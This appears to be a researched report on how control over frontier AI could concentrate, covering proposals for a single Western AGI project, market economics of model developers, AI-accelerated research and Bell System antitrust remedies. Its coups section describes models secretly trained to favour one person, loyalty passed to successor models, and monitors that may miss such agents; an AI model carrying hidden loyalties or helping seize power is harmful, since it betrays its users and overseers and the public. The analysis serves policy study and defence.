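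The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. If every share carried a vote, all nine founders together would have 67 per cent, so losing any one would leave the rest short of two-thirds. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people want.

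### One project or several?

The first argument for merging AI projects is that a company afraid of falling behind its rivals has a reason to cut safety work, and a single project would have no domestic rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this but expects the gain to be modest, because teams inside one project can race too, governments could regulate several projects, and competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research.

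Pooling Western chips in a single project might lengthen the American lead over China and leave time for a pause at a dangerous moment. But it might also lead China to pool its own chips or try harder to steal models. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to explain a pause.

Security is a better argument for merging. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 10 per cent chance per year of losing its best model to thieves. The chance of at least one such theft in a year is 41 per cent. A single laboratory with the same defences would have a 10 per cent chance, or 27 per cent if it attracted three times as many attacks. But the government could also protect five separate laboratories. If it cut each one's risk to 2 per cent, the combined risk would fall to about 10 per cent, no worse than for the single laboratory.

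Preventing theft is a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one careless laboratory. Exposing abuse of power is closer to a best-shot problem, because one capable and honest rival may be enough to stop it. Suppose the leaders of each laboratory have a 2 per cent chance of trying to seize power with their AI. With five laboratories, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that somebody tries, but if the others stop at least four out of five attempts, a successful seizure is no more likely than with one laboratory and no rivals.

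A merged project would be easier to oversee because officials would have only one organisation to inspect. But the government and the laboratory would be less independent of each other, since the president and a few advisers would deal with a single project. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty built into a model. Gibbons draws a similar lesson from nuclear weapons, because an American president can order their use without anyone else's approval. The heads of AI companies already make large decisions almost alone, so leaving things as they are does not remove the problem.

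Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. A charter could require the project to let many companies sell its models and could limit its political spending, but the people running a very powerful project might ignore it. Barnett and Scher are just as worried about a lasting bad regime, yet they consider lightly regulated private development untenable. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments can regulate several projects well. Rules strict enough to stop companies racing would themselves give the government a lot of central control.

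Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. A country that believed this and had no share in a single AI project would have a strong reason to race against it or sabotage it.

### What governments had begun by December 2026

No government has merged its leading AI laboratories. In the United States, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is a task force with 120 days to write a report, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory. Its reported tasks include considering whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security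 breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

European governments have come closer to a CERN for AI. On 2 December France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, which Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) described as a historic public-private venture. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a non-profit laboratory will study models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science. Its first phase is meant to combine more than €1 billion in resources, including €800 million from private partners over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

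The seven countries are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours of chip time a year, which would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, a year's allowance would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, a seventh of the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. The laboratory could do useful research with that, but it would not replace the companies at the frontier or stop them from racing.

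The EU is separately trying to build more computing capacity. In July it invited bids for seven large computing centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). CERN itself has agreed to develop a large physics model with the French company Mistral, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

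### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Advanced chips are a bottleneck somewhat like bomb-grade uranium, because few companies can make them and the sites that use them in bulk are conspicuous. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. But a bomb will always need kilograms of fissile material, while better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given AI capability needs. If that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years, and a fixed threshold set for today's models would miss it.

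Large training runs are also becoming easier to spread across distant sites, because new methods can cut the data that chips must exchange by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups have trained fairly small models on chips on different continents, though the models did worse on tests than others of their size. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can use the same methods on far more chips. Spreading out the chips makes them harder to find and shut down, but control over the chip supply still matters.

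An AI model is much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A spy who stole a bomb design still had to make the plutonium, whereas somebody who copies a model's parameters has the finished model, and the owner may not notice because nothing is missing. The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, no authority can recall it. Controlling AI therefore has to rely more on secrecy than nuclear control did, and nuclear secrecy failed within four years.

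AI's commercial position is also very different from that of atomic energy. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the American government started the atomic programme and controlled it throughout. When Congress created the government's monopoly in 1946, there was almost no private industry to take over. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, adds that businesspeople with large conflicts of interest lead AI, so when they warn of disaster, others suspect them of wanting rules that protect their position. A government that merged the AI companies would have to buy or seize some of the most valuable firms in the world. Advocates of open markets would expect the companies' hundreds of millions of users to get worse, more expensive products.

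The nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspections in return for technology, may also be hard to copy for AI. Ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, so suppliers could sell it at limited risk, but the same AI model can help a biologist develop a vaccine or a weapon. Forethought's treaty would let well-behaved outsiders buy access to the project's models over the internet. This is more like selling electricity than selling a reactor, because the supplier can cut buyers off at any time. Countries that dislike this dependence would have a reason to build their own models, and reducing reliance on American and Chinese suppliers is already one aim of the European laboratory.

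The work of Lilienthal's consultants is most useful for verification. A data centre that trains a frontier model can look much like one that runs ordinary online services, so inspectors who find one still have to learn what its chips are doing. A developer could also divide a large training run among several cloud providers to keep each part below the legal threshold. In one training run over the internet, the chips exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic to notice. Governments could recreate the consultants' "red light" by requiring a licence to hold more than a certain number of advanced chips. An unlicensed cluster would then be a violation whatever its purpose. But governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards, and many harmless businesses would need licences.

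None of this would bind a rival power that stayed outside. China could join Forethought's project, but only as a later member, and the United States could outvote all the other members on ordinary decisions. The Soviet Union rejected a similar position in 1946. There is little sign of better terms, since NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar* reports that Trump does not intend to cooperate with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI.

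## The frontier AI industry: why control concentrates

Even if governments leave the AI companies separate, competition could reduce their number. A frontier model costs a great deal to build, and companies that can't recover the money have to leave the market or sell. This section is about private control, meaning how few companies can develop the strongest models and what power that gives them over everyone else.

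For now the number of developers is growing. The OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. At the top of the market, only eight developers had a model that no rival could beat at its price, though three years earlier there had been two.

Revenue is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion a year and cites an estimate of almost $200 billion for all generative AI, so the two companies take about half the market. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 per cent of the market, and Microsoft had another 30 per cent from products built on OpenAI's models. These figures come from different estimates and are only roughly comparable, but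 OpenAI's share has clearly fallen.

### When rivals match each other's spending

Korinek and Vipra attribute the pressure towards concentration to the way average costs fall as a model is used more. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 took about $130 million of computing, regardless of how many people later used it. That is $130 per user with a million users, but $1.30 with 100 million. Running a model is cheap by comparison. In 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), which was probably close to its own cost. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and answer health questions, so the cost of training it is spread across many markets.

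A growing market can support more AI firms even when training costs are high, unless firms spend more on each model as the market grows. The economist John Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* uses this kind of escalating spending to explain why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. Suppose a competitive model costs $1 billion to train, and each customer yields $100 after running costs. Thirty million customers then yield $3 billion, enough to support three firms. If the market grows tenfold, it can support thirty firms at the same training cost, but still only three if rivals respond by spending ten times as much on each model.

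| Customers | Cost of a competitive model | Firms the market supports |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $1 billion | 3 |
| 300 million | $1 billion | 30 |
| 300 million | $5 billion | 6 |
| 300 million | $10 billion | 3 |
| 300 million | $15 billion | 2 |

Market growth gives firms a reason to spend more. In the large market with thirty firms, each has 10 million customers and just recovers the $1 billion it spent. A firm that spends $10 billion makes a profit if its better model attracts more than 100 million customers, or a third of the market. In the original market, it could not have recovered $10 billion even with every customer. Once one firm spends that much, the others must match it, settle for customers who want a cheaper model, or leave the market.

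This works only if many customers will switch to a better model. Someone who wants help with a letter may not care which model is best, so developers of cheaper models can survive on such work without competing at the frontier. That may be why the OECD found 47 developers but only eight at the frontier.

Korinek and Vipra expect the number of firms to shrink if the cost of staying competitive rises faster than the market. They cite an estimate that spending on computing to train frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. Revenue seems to have kept up. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. On these figures, the market should have had room for more firms. But the estimate of training costs covers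 only final training runs, and spending on the experiments and failed attempts before them may have grown faster.

Companies have also committed to spending money they have not yet earned. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, almost unchanged since September. Four of its computing contracts total about $710 billion over several years, 14 times that annual revenue. OpenAI did not confirm the revenue figure, and said its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. If revenue did stay flat, OpenAI would have trouble meeting these commitments.

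### What falling prices mean

The OECD found that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, which is good evidence of competition today. But low prices can also drive firms out. If competition cuts the yield per customer in the example from $100 to $35, the original 30 million customers support only one firm.

Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that AI prices barely covered running costs, which would leave almost nothing to pay for training. They compare this with the online platforms of the early 2000s, when many companies lost money for years because each hoped to outlast its rivals. The few survivors then earned monopoly profits. AI developers may have found a way to avoid such losses, because agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots. The OECD points out that a customer's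 total bill can therefore rise while the price per token falls.

The market leader has also changed often. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had beaten the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The OECD finds that a model now stays on the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. Korinek and Vipra say concentration would be little cause for concern if competition stayed this fierce, but they worry that it won't.

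The leading company changes often, which shows that several companies can afford to compete, but this is much weaker evidence that a new one could join them. xAI rose quickly because its founder was willing to spend whatever was necessary, and few people are like that.

### Chips, staff and data

Nearly all the developers depend on the same few suppliers. Nvidia made about 90 per cent of the specialised chips called graphics processing units in 2023, according to the OECD, and three companies had 74 per cent of the market for rented cloud computing. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, head of the American competition agency, calls the rivalry among model developers "pretty ferocious". He sees more danger in chips, power and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze the developers or a company could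 buy control of something they all need.

Suppose three developers each earn $1.5 billion after running costs, and a model would cost $1 billion to train if several firms sold chips. A sole chip supplier could raise its prices until training cost $1.5 billion. It would then collect all the industry's profit without offering its own model, and customers would still see three developers competing hard. It could also decide which developers got scarce chips first.

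Newcomers could still rent many AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-funded laboratories together use less than half of the world's AI computing power. But their share has been rising and may become much larger within a few years. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025, and the OECD reports a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Google designs its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing theirs, which weakens Nvidia's hold on the chip market but mainly helps companies that are already very large.

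Skilled researchers are also scarce, and they prefer to work where there are enough chips to try out their ideas. A newcomer usually has to pay extra to hire them away from a leading company. Good researchers also find ways to train a model with less computing, which makes them worth more to a company than their salaries. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022, which leaves fewer people in universities to teach the next generation.

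Data gives the incumbents a smaller advantage than chips do. Google can train on YouTube videos and Meta on posts from Facebook and Instagram, while outsiders can collect data from less and less of the internet. One study found that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data collection. A company with many users also collects their conversations, which it can use to improve the next model and attract more users.

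But that loop may be weak. In work that Korinek and Vipra cite, the economist Joshua Gans showed that extra data can help lagging firms more than leading ones if each addition is worth less than the one before. Suppose a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Going from one million to four million conversations halves the errors, but adding the same three million to 100 million cuts them by only about 1.5 per cent. Developers who are short of data can also use more computing power to generate it with their existing models. And a chatbot, unlike a social network, does not become more useful because a user's friends use it.

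### Cloud companies that own part of their customers

The suppliers of computing have bought large stakes in the developers. Korinek and Vipra's 2024 list includes Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as investors in Anthropic. Microsoft alone had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. Much of this money returns to the investor when the developer pays for computing.

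Owning shares in a rival can give a company less reason to compete with it. Suppose a cloud company sells its own AI model and owns a quarter of a rival developer. If it wins a customer worth $100 from that rival, its stake loses $25 in value, so it gains only $75. It also loses the revenue from computing that the rival would have bought from it to serve that customer. Competition can therefore weaken without a secret agreement, because each company is acting in its own interest.

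Cloud providers also have leverage over the AI companies they supply. Microsoft was at first OpenAI's only cloud provider while developing its own models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI has since reduced the risk by buying computing power from several companies, including Oracle and CoreWeave.

A large company can get much of the effect of a takeover without buying the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Inflection continued to exist but was less of a rival. Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with other start-ups that year.

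Developers have also tried to stop investors from funding their competitors. In October 2024 OpenAI asked investors in its latest funding round, including Nvidia, not to back its rivals. But in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft therefore has a stake in the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, while also competing with them.

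These links also have benefits. If a chip supplier and a developer each add a profit margin, the customer pays both. A combined company may make more profit by charging less. Ownership can also solve the hold-up problem that vaccine makers face. A developer that has built its software around one supplier's chips is vulnerable if that supplier raises prices, but a supplier that owns part of the developer has less reason to do so. Although the investments have left fewer developers independent, they have kept more of them in business. Anthropic, for example, probably could not have entered the race without money on this scale.

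### Personal agents that are hard to leave

People can switch chatbots in a minute, and most lose little by doing so. Personal agents are harder to leave because they learn a user's habits and act through the user's email, calendar and bank accounts. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun argues that AI companies are turning to agents for this reason. Models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so companies need another way to keep customers.

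Suppose connecting a new agent to every account and teaching it the user's preferences takes $480 worth of the user's time. If the user thinks a year ahead, their current provider can charge up to $40 a month more than an equally good competitor before they have a reason to leave. A newcomer could compensate users for that time, but compensating 30 million of them would cost $14.4 billion, compared with $1 billion for a competitive model in the earlier example.

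Large companies can also build their agents into products people already use. Google has built Gemini into its search engine and Android phones, Meta offers Muse through WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft includes Copilot in Office. These companies can then restrict rival agents' access to the same services, which makes a rival a poor substitute, however good its model is, because it cannot read a user's messages or book through their favourite app.

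Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Much of his argument is a forecast, and he accepts that the market for agents is still competitive. Lock-in may also be weaker than he fears, since a new agent could do the tedious work of moving its owner's accounts and preferences. But the old provider would have to give it access, which is why he wants rules that require agents and services to work together.

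He also worries about what a dominant agent could do to its users. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel cannot easily tell whether it chose the best one or the one that paid the highest commission. Sellers would be in a weak position too, because a hotel could lose most of its guests if the agent stopped recommending it.

### AI that speeds up its maker's research

A company with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and think it could put one laboratory so far ahead that nobody could compete with it. The loop was largely a prediction when they wrote, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since found evidence of it inside Anthropic.

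METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal test results and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the change. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

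People still lead most of Anthropic's AI research and development. According to the company's own measurements, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude leads 26 per cent of this work and takes some part in more than 90 per cent. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's judgement that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important stages of training.

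The effect on a latecomer depends on whether it can get equally good AI to help with its own research. Suppose it starts one year behind, and the leader doubles its speed. If the latecomer continues at the old speed, after a year it is two years behind, measured in progress at the old pace. If the leader's speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range, it is 1.3 years behind. If the latecomer also doubles its speed, it can cover the original gap in six months instead of twelve.

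Latecomers can rent the leaders' public models, which makes the second case possible. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, that the acceleration is clear only when one counts models that Anthropic had not released, which competitors cannot buy. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

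There is no sign yet that followers are falling far behind. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones on general tests over the past year. That comparison covers released models, so it could miss a gap opening between unreleased ones.

### Does a latecomer need more chips or better methods?

The cost of computing may be a smaller barrier than the size of the data centres suggests. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that would cost less than $140 million, which many companies could afford.

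*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026), explains why the size of the first stage of training is a poor guide to how capable a model will be. In this stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and researchers measure its errors as "loss". In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and solving problems, which can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

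Better methods help a latecomer, but they aren't enough to catch a leader that uses them too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less computing to reach the same level of ability. Suppose new methods cut that need by two-thirds. A latecomer can then build last year's $1 billion model for about $330 million, but a leader that still spends $1 billion gets a model that would have cost $3 billion with the old methods. For a model of a given quality, Ferguson is right that building a competitive one seems to be getting cheaper, but the cost of having the best model can rise at the same time.

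Control also concentrates because laboratories now keep most of their research to themselves. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they published fairly freely, so a good idea soon lowered everybody's costs. A latecomer today may be able to afford the final training run but not the many experiments the leader ran to learn how to set it up. Open-weight models narrow this gap because other developers can study and build on them.

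Chips still matter. McCandlish, in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, regards computing as an important foundation for AI research. Computing may matter even more as AI does more of that research. A laboratory that now has to hire a thousand researchers could instead run thousands of AI agents, if it has the chips. When Anthropic measured this year, it already had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. This would ease the shortage of talent, but mostly for companies that could afford the computing.

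### From market power to political power

Korinek and Vipra think a company that controlled AI systems able to do any mental work would have power far beyond its market, and could perhaps overthrow a government. Few people worry about that with a dominant search engine. The argument rests on the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to produce goods and pay taxes. Any of them can refuse, and enough refusals can bring a ruler down.

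If an illegal seizure of power needs the help of 10,000 people, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only 50 people, that chance rises to 95 per cent. People influence one another, and many will go along with a coup that seems to be winning, so large plots succeed more often than this calculation implies, but the number of people who have to be persuaded or frightened still matters a great deal.

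Power could also shift without anyone plotting to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, from January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied most of a country's output, a government could collect its revenue from a few companies and would lose less by ignoring everybody else. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument that year in *The Intelligence Curse*, comparing such a state to one that is funded by oil and has little reason to educate its people. Elections and courts might survive for a long time, but citizens would have less to bargain with if a government began to weaken those institutions.

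In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies deliberately seize power.

The simplest route is to replace people who might refuse orders with AI that obeys whoever is in charge. A president who controlled an army of autonomous weapons would not need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. This route suits people who already hold office, because they can introduce the systems openly and for ordinary reasons, such as saving money.

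Secret loyalties would be harder to detect. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally while favouring one person's interests when it mattered. If the company sold that model to ministries and armed forces, that person could have influence in all of them. A model that helps to train its successors could also pass the loyalty on. Anthropic monitors its agents and blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions in the sample it published, but such checks target agents that depart from the company's instructions, so they may not catch an agent that is following improper instructions from the company's leaders.

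The third route is exclusive access to the strongest AI. A small group could use models that nobody else has to plan its moves, break into an opponent's computers or design new weapons. Private leads matter most for this route, because defenders can use a similar model if several developers have one. When a company's internal models are far ahead of anything it has released, only the people who control them know what the models can do.

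Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that governments ensure no one person commands all the military AI, and give several independent bodies access to the most capable systems. Many of these measures cost little. But those who must adopt them include heads of state and company leaders who might one day want to break them, so it helps to put them in place before anyone has an obvious reason to attempt a coup.

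### How soon, and who would stop it?

Sceptics doubt that AI will replace enough soldiers and officials for any of this to work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions adopt new technology slowly even when it is capable, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect there to be years in which to notice the danger and change the law. This seems right about replacing a civil service, which would take many visible decisions. It applies less to secret loyalties or a sudden lead in hacking, because neither requires an institution to dismiss its staff.

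Companies also remain vulnerable to the state. A laboratory needs electricity, chips, many employees and the protection of the courts, and police can enter its data centres. AI company leaders who wanted to seize power would probably need allies in the government or the armed forces. For now, that makes a president or a general more likely to seize power than a company leader, and it weakens the case for reducing private power by giving the strongest AI to the state. Advocates of central governance would answer that a public body can at least work under published laws, overseen by a legislature and courts.

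Some people who fear AI itself think the coup argument assumes too much success in controlling it. Plotters can rely on AI only if it does what they want. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, doubt that developers will learn to ensure this in time. Someone who shares that doubt will care more about stopping dangerous development than about who owns it. If developers do learn to make AI reliably obedient, they will reduce the risk of losing control of it but also make it more useful to plotters.

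Competition is the most obvious safeguard against a coup, and the one that advocates of open markets, dispersed defence and anti-monopoly law can all support. With several developers of similar strength, a government or a newspaper could use one company's model to check another's. But companies racing each other may neglect safety, and Korinek and Vipra warn that society may therefore have to accept less competition at some point to avoid a greater harm.

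## The Bell System: what forced licensing and break-up did, and what AI remedies would copy

Competition can restrain a powerful company only if rivals can enter its market and reach its customers. The American government tried to make that possible in the telephone industry by making AT&T license its patents in 1956 and breaking the company up in 1984. Economists have measured how each remedy affected invention, so the AT&T case provides unusually good evidence about the remedies people now propose for AI.

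AT&T and its subsidiaries formed the Bell System. In 1956 its operating companies controlled 85 per cent of local telephone facilities in the United States. They bought all their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90 per cent of American telephone equipment. Bell's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

### Free patents in 1956

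The Justice Department sued in 1949, accusing Bell of shutting rivals out of the equipment market. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three competing companies. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the break-up. The defense secretary wrote that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In January 1956 the government settled for a milder decree. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable fee, and it had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

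Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimated how much the free licences helped other inventors. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted how often other companies cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with patents from the same year and technical class that had received equally many citations before the lawsuit. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents were cited more often from 1955, soon after Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in the settlement talks, until around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

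In those six years other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17 per cent more than the expected 0.115. General Electric and three other large companies already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements, and their citations did not increase. That makes it unlikely that the increase came simply from Bell's fields becoming more popular.

Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the gain. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for older and larger companies. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of the sales price, and less to companies that could offer patents in exchange, which start-ups usually couldn't do.

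In telephone equipment, where 42 per cent of the patents had their main use, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Bell's operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could legally copy a Bell telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to.

The decree did little damage to Bell's research, but a similar order might lead an AI company to cut its own. Bell could not enter the industries where the free patents helped, so the companies using them there took no customers from it. Regulators also set Bell's prices to allow a certain return on its investment, which gave it little reason to cut research. A developer that had to license its AI models would be helping direct competitors, and no regulator guarantees its return.

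### The break-up of 1984

Regulators spent decades trying to open the telephone market with rules. In 1974 the Justice Department sued again, complaining that Bell refused to connect rival equipment and long-distance companies to its local networks. The Department of Defense again pressed for a settlement, but this time the government's lead lawyer, William Baxter, held out. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local operating companies, which became seven independent firms two years later. These firms had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not make equipment.

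The local companies no longer had a reason to favour Western Electric. Its share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which Bell was active with closely related ones in which it was not. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts, an increase of 19 per cent (margin of error 7 to 31 per cent). Other telecommunications companies raised their research spending from about 4 per cent of sales to about 6 per cent, which suggests that they were inventing more and not just patenting more. Companies that had patented before produced 63 per cent of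 the increase in patents. Many firms apparently had the skills already but had lacked a way to reach customers.

Many people at the time feared that the break-up would harm Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to estimate how many patents Bell would have filed if it had stayed whole. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than estimated, a drop of 24 per cent, but about 16 more a year that ranked among the most cited tenth in their field. Work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes.

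That is reassuring about the first few years, but the data stop in 1990. In 1996 AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs as part of Lucent, an equipment maker that shrank drastically after the telecommunications crash of 2001. A protected monopoly might have paid for basic research longer, but it might also have suppressed some results. AT&T did so in 1934, when Bell Labs built an answering machine and managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if calls could be recorded.

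The Bell System is only one case, but Watzinger and Schnitzer also studied the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport against rival refiners. They found that oil patents rose by about 15 per cent. Even so, they warn in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023) that a break-up can be enormously expensive, and that governments should use one only when the benefits are large and no cheaper remedy would achieve them.

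### Which remedy fits which cause

Making Bell license its patents for free worked only in industries where Bell did not control the customers. A remedy for AI therefore has to address whatever is keeping rivals out.

| AI proposal | Nearest Bell precedent | Cause of concentration it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing models or sharing data | Free patents, 1956 | Methods and data that only the leaders have |
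| Interoperability and portable agents | Rules on connecting other makers' telephones | The cost of leaving a personal agent |
| Equal access to chips and cloud computing | Equal access for long-distance companies, 1984 | Dependence on a few suppliers |
| Separating cloud owners from AI developers | Break-up, 1984 | Suppliers that compete with their customers or own part of them |
| Utility-style regulation | Price regulation of Bell | Training costs that favour whoever has the most users |
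| Publicly owned computing | None | The price of computing |

### Sharing data: the Google search order

The largest current test of forced sharing concerns Google's search engine, which handles about 90 per cent of American searches. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Google paid Apple alone $20 billion in 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) recounts that these contracts deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve, and that even a little extra data can help a small search engine a lot.

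Mehta's remedies, announced in September 2025, resemble the 1956 decree more than the break-up. Google must give "qualified competitors" part of its search index and some data on how people use its results. It must also supply them with search results for five years, while they build their own systems. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, competitors may not use those results to train language models, and Google does not have to hand over its algorithms or trained models.

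Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also let Google keep paying for default status, provided its partners can change the default every year. He accepted that banning the payments could stimulate competition, but feared a ban would harm the companies that depend on them. He was more willing to allow the payments because AI companies now had the money to challenge Google.

The government has appealed against that part of the ruling, and Mehta has said he will reconsider a payment ban if competition does not recover. Google's payments gave it control of the route to customers. Bell had the same kind of control in telephones, which made free patents useless to its rivals there. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) points out that Google's hold on distribution already extends to AI assistants, since its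 Gemini model will power AI features on iPhones.

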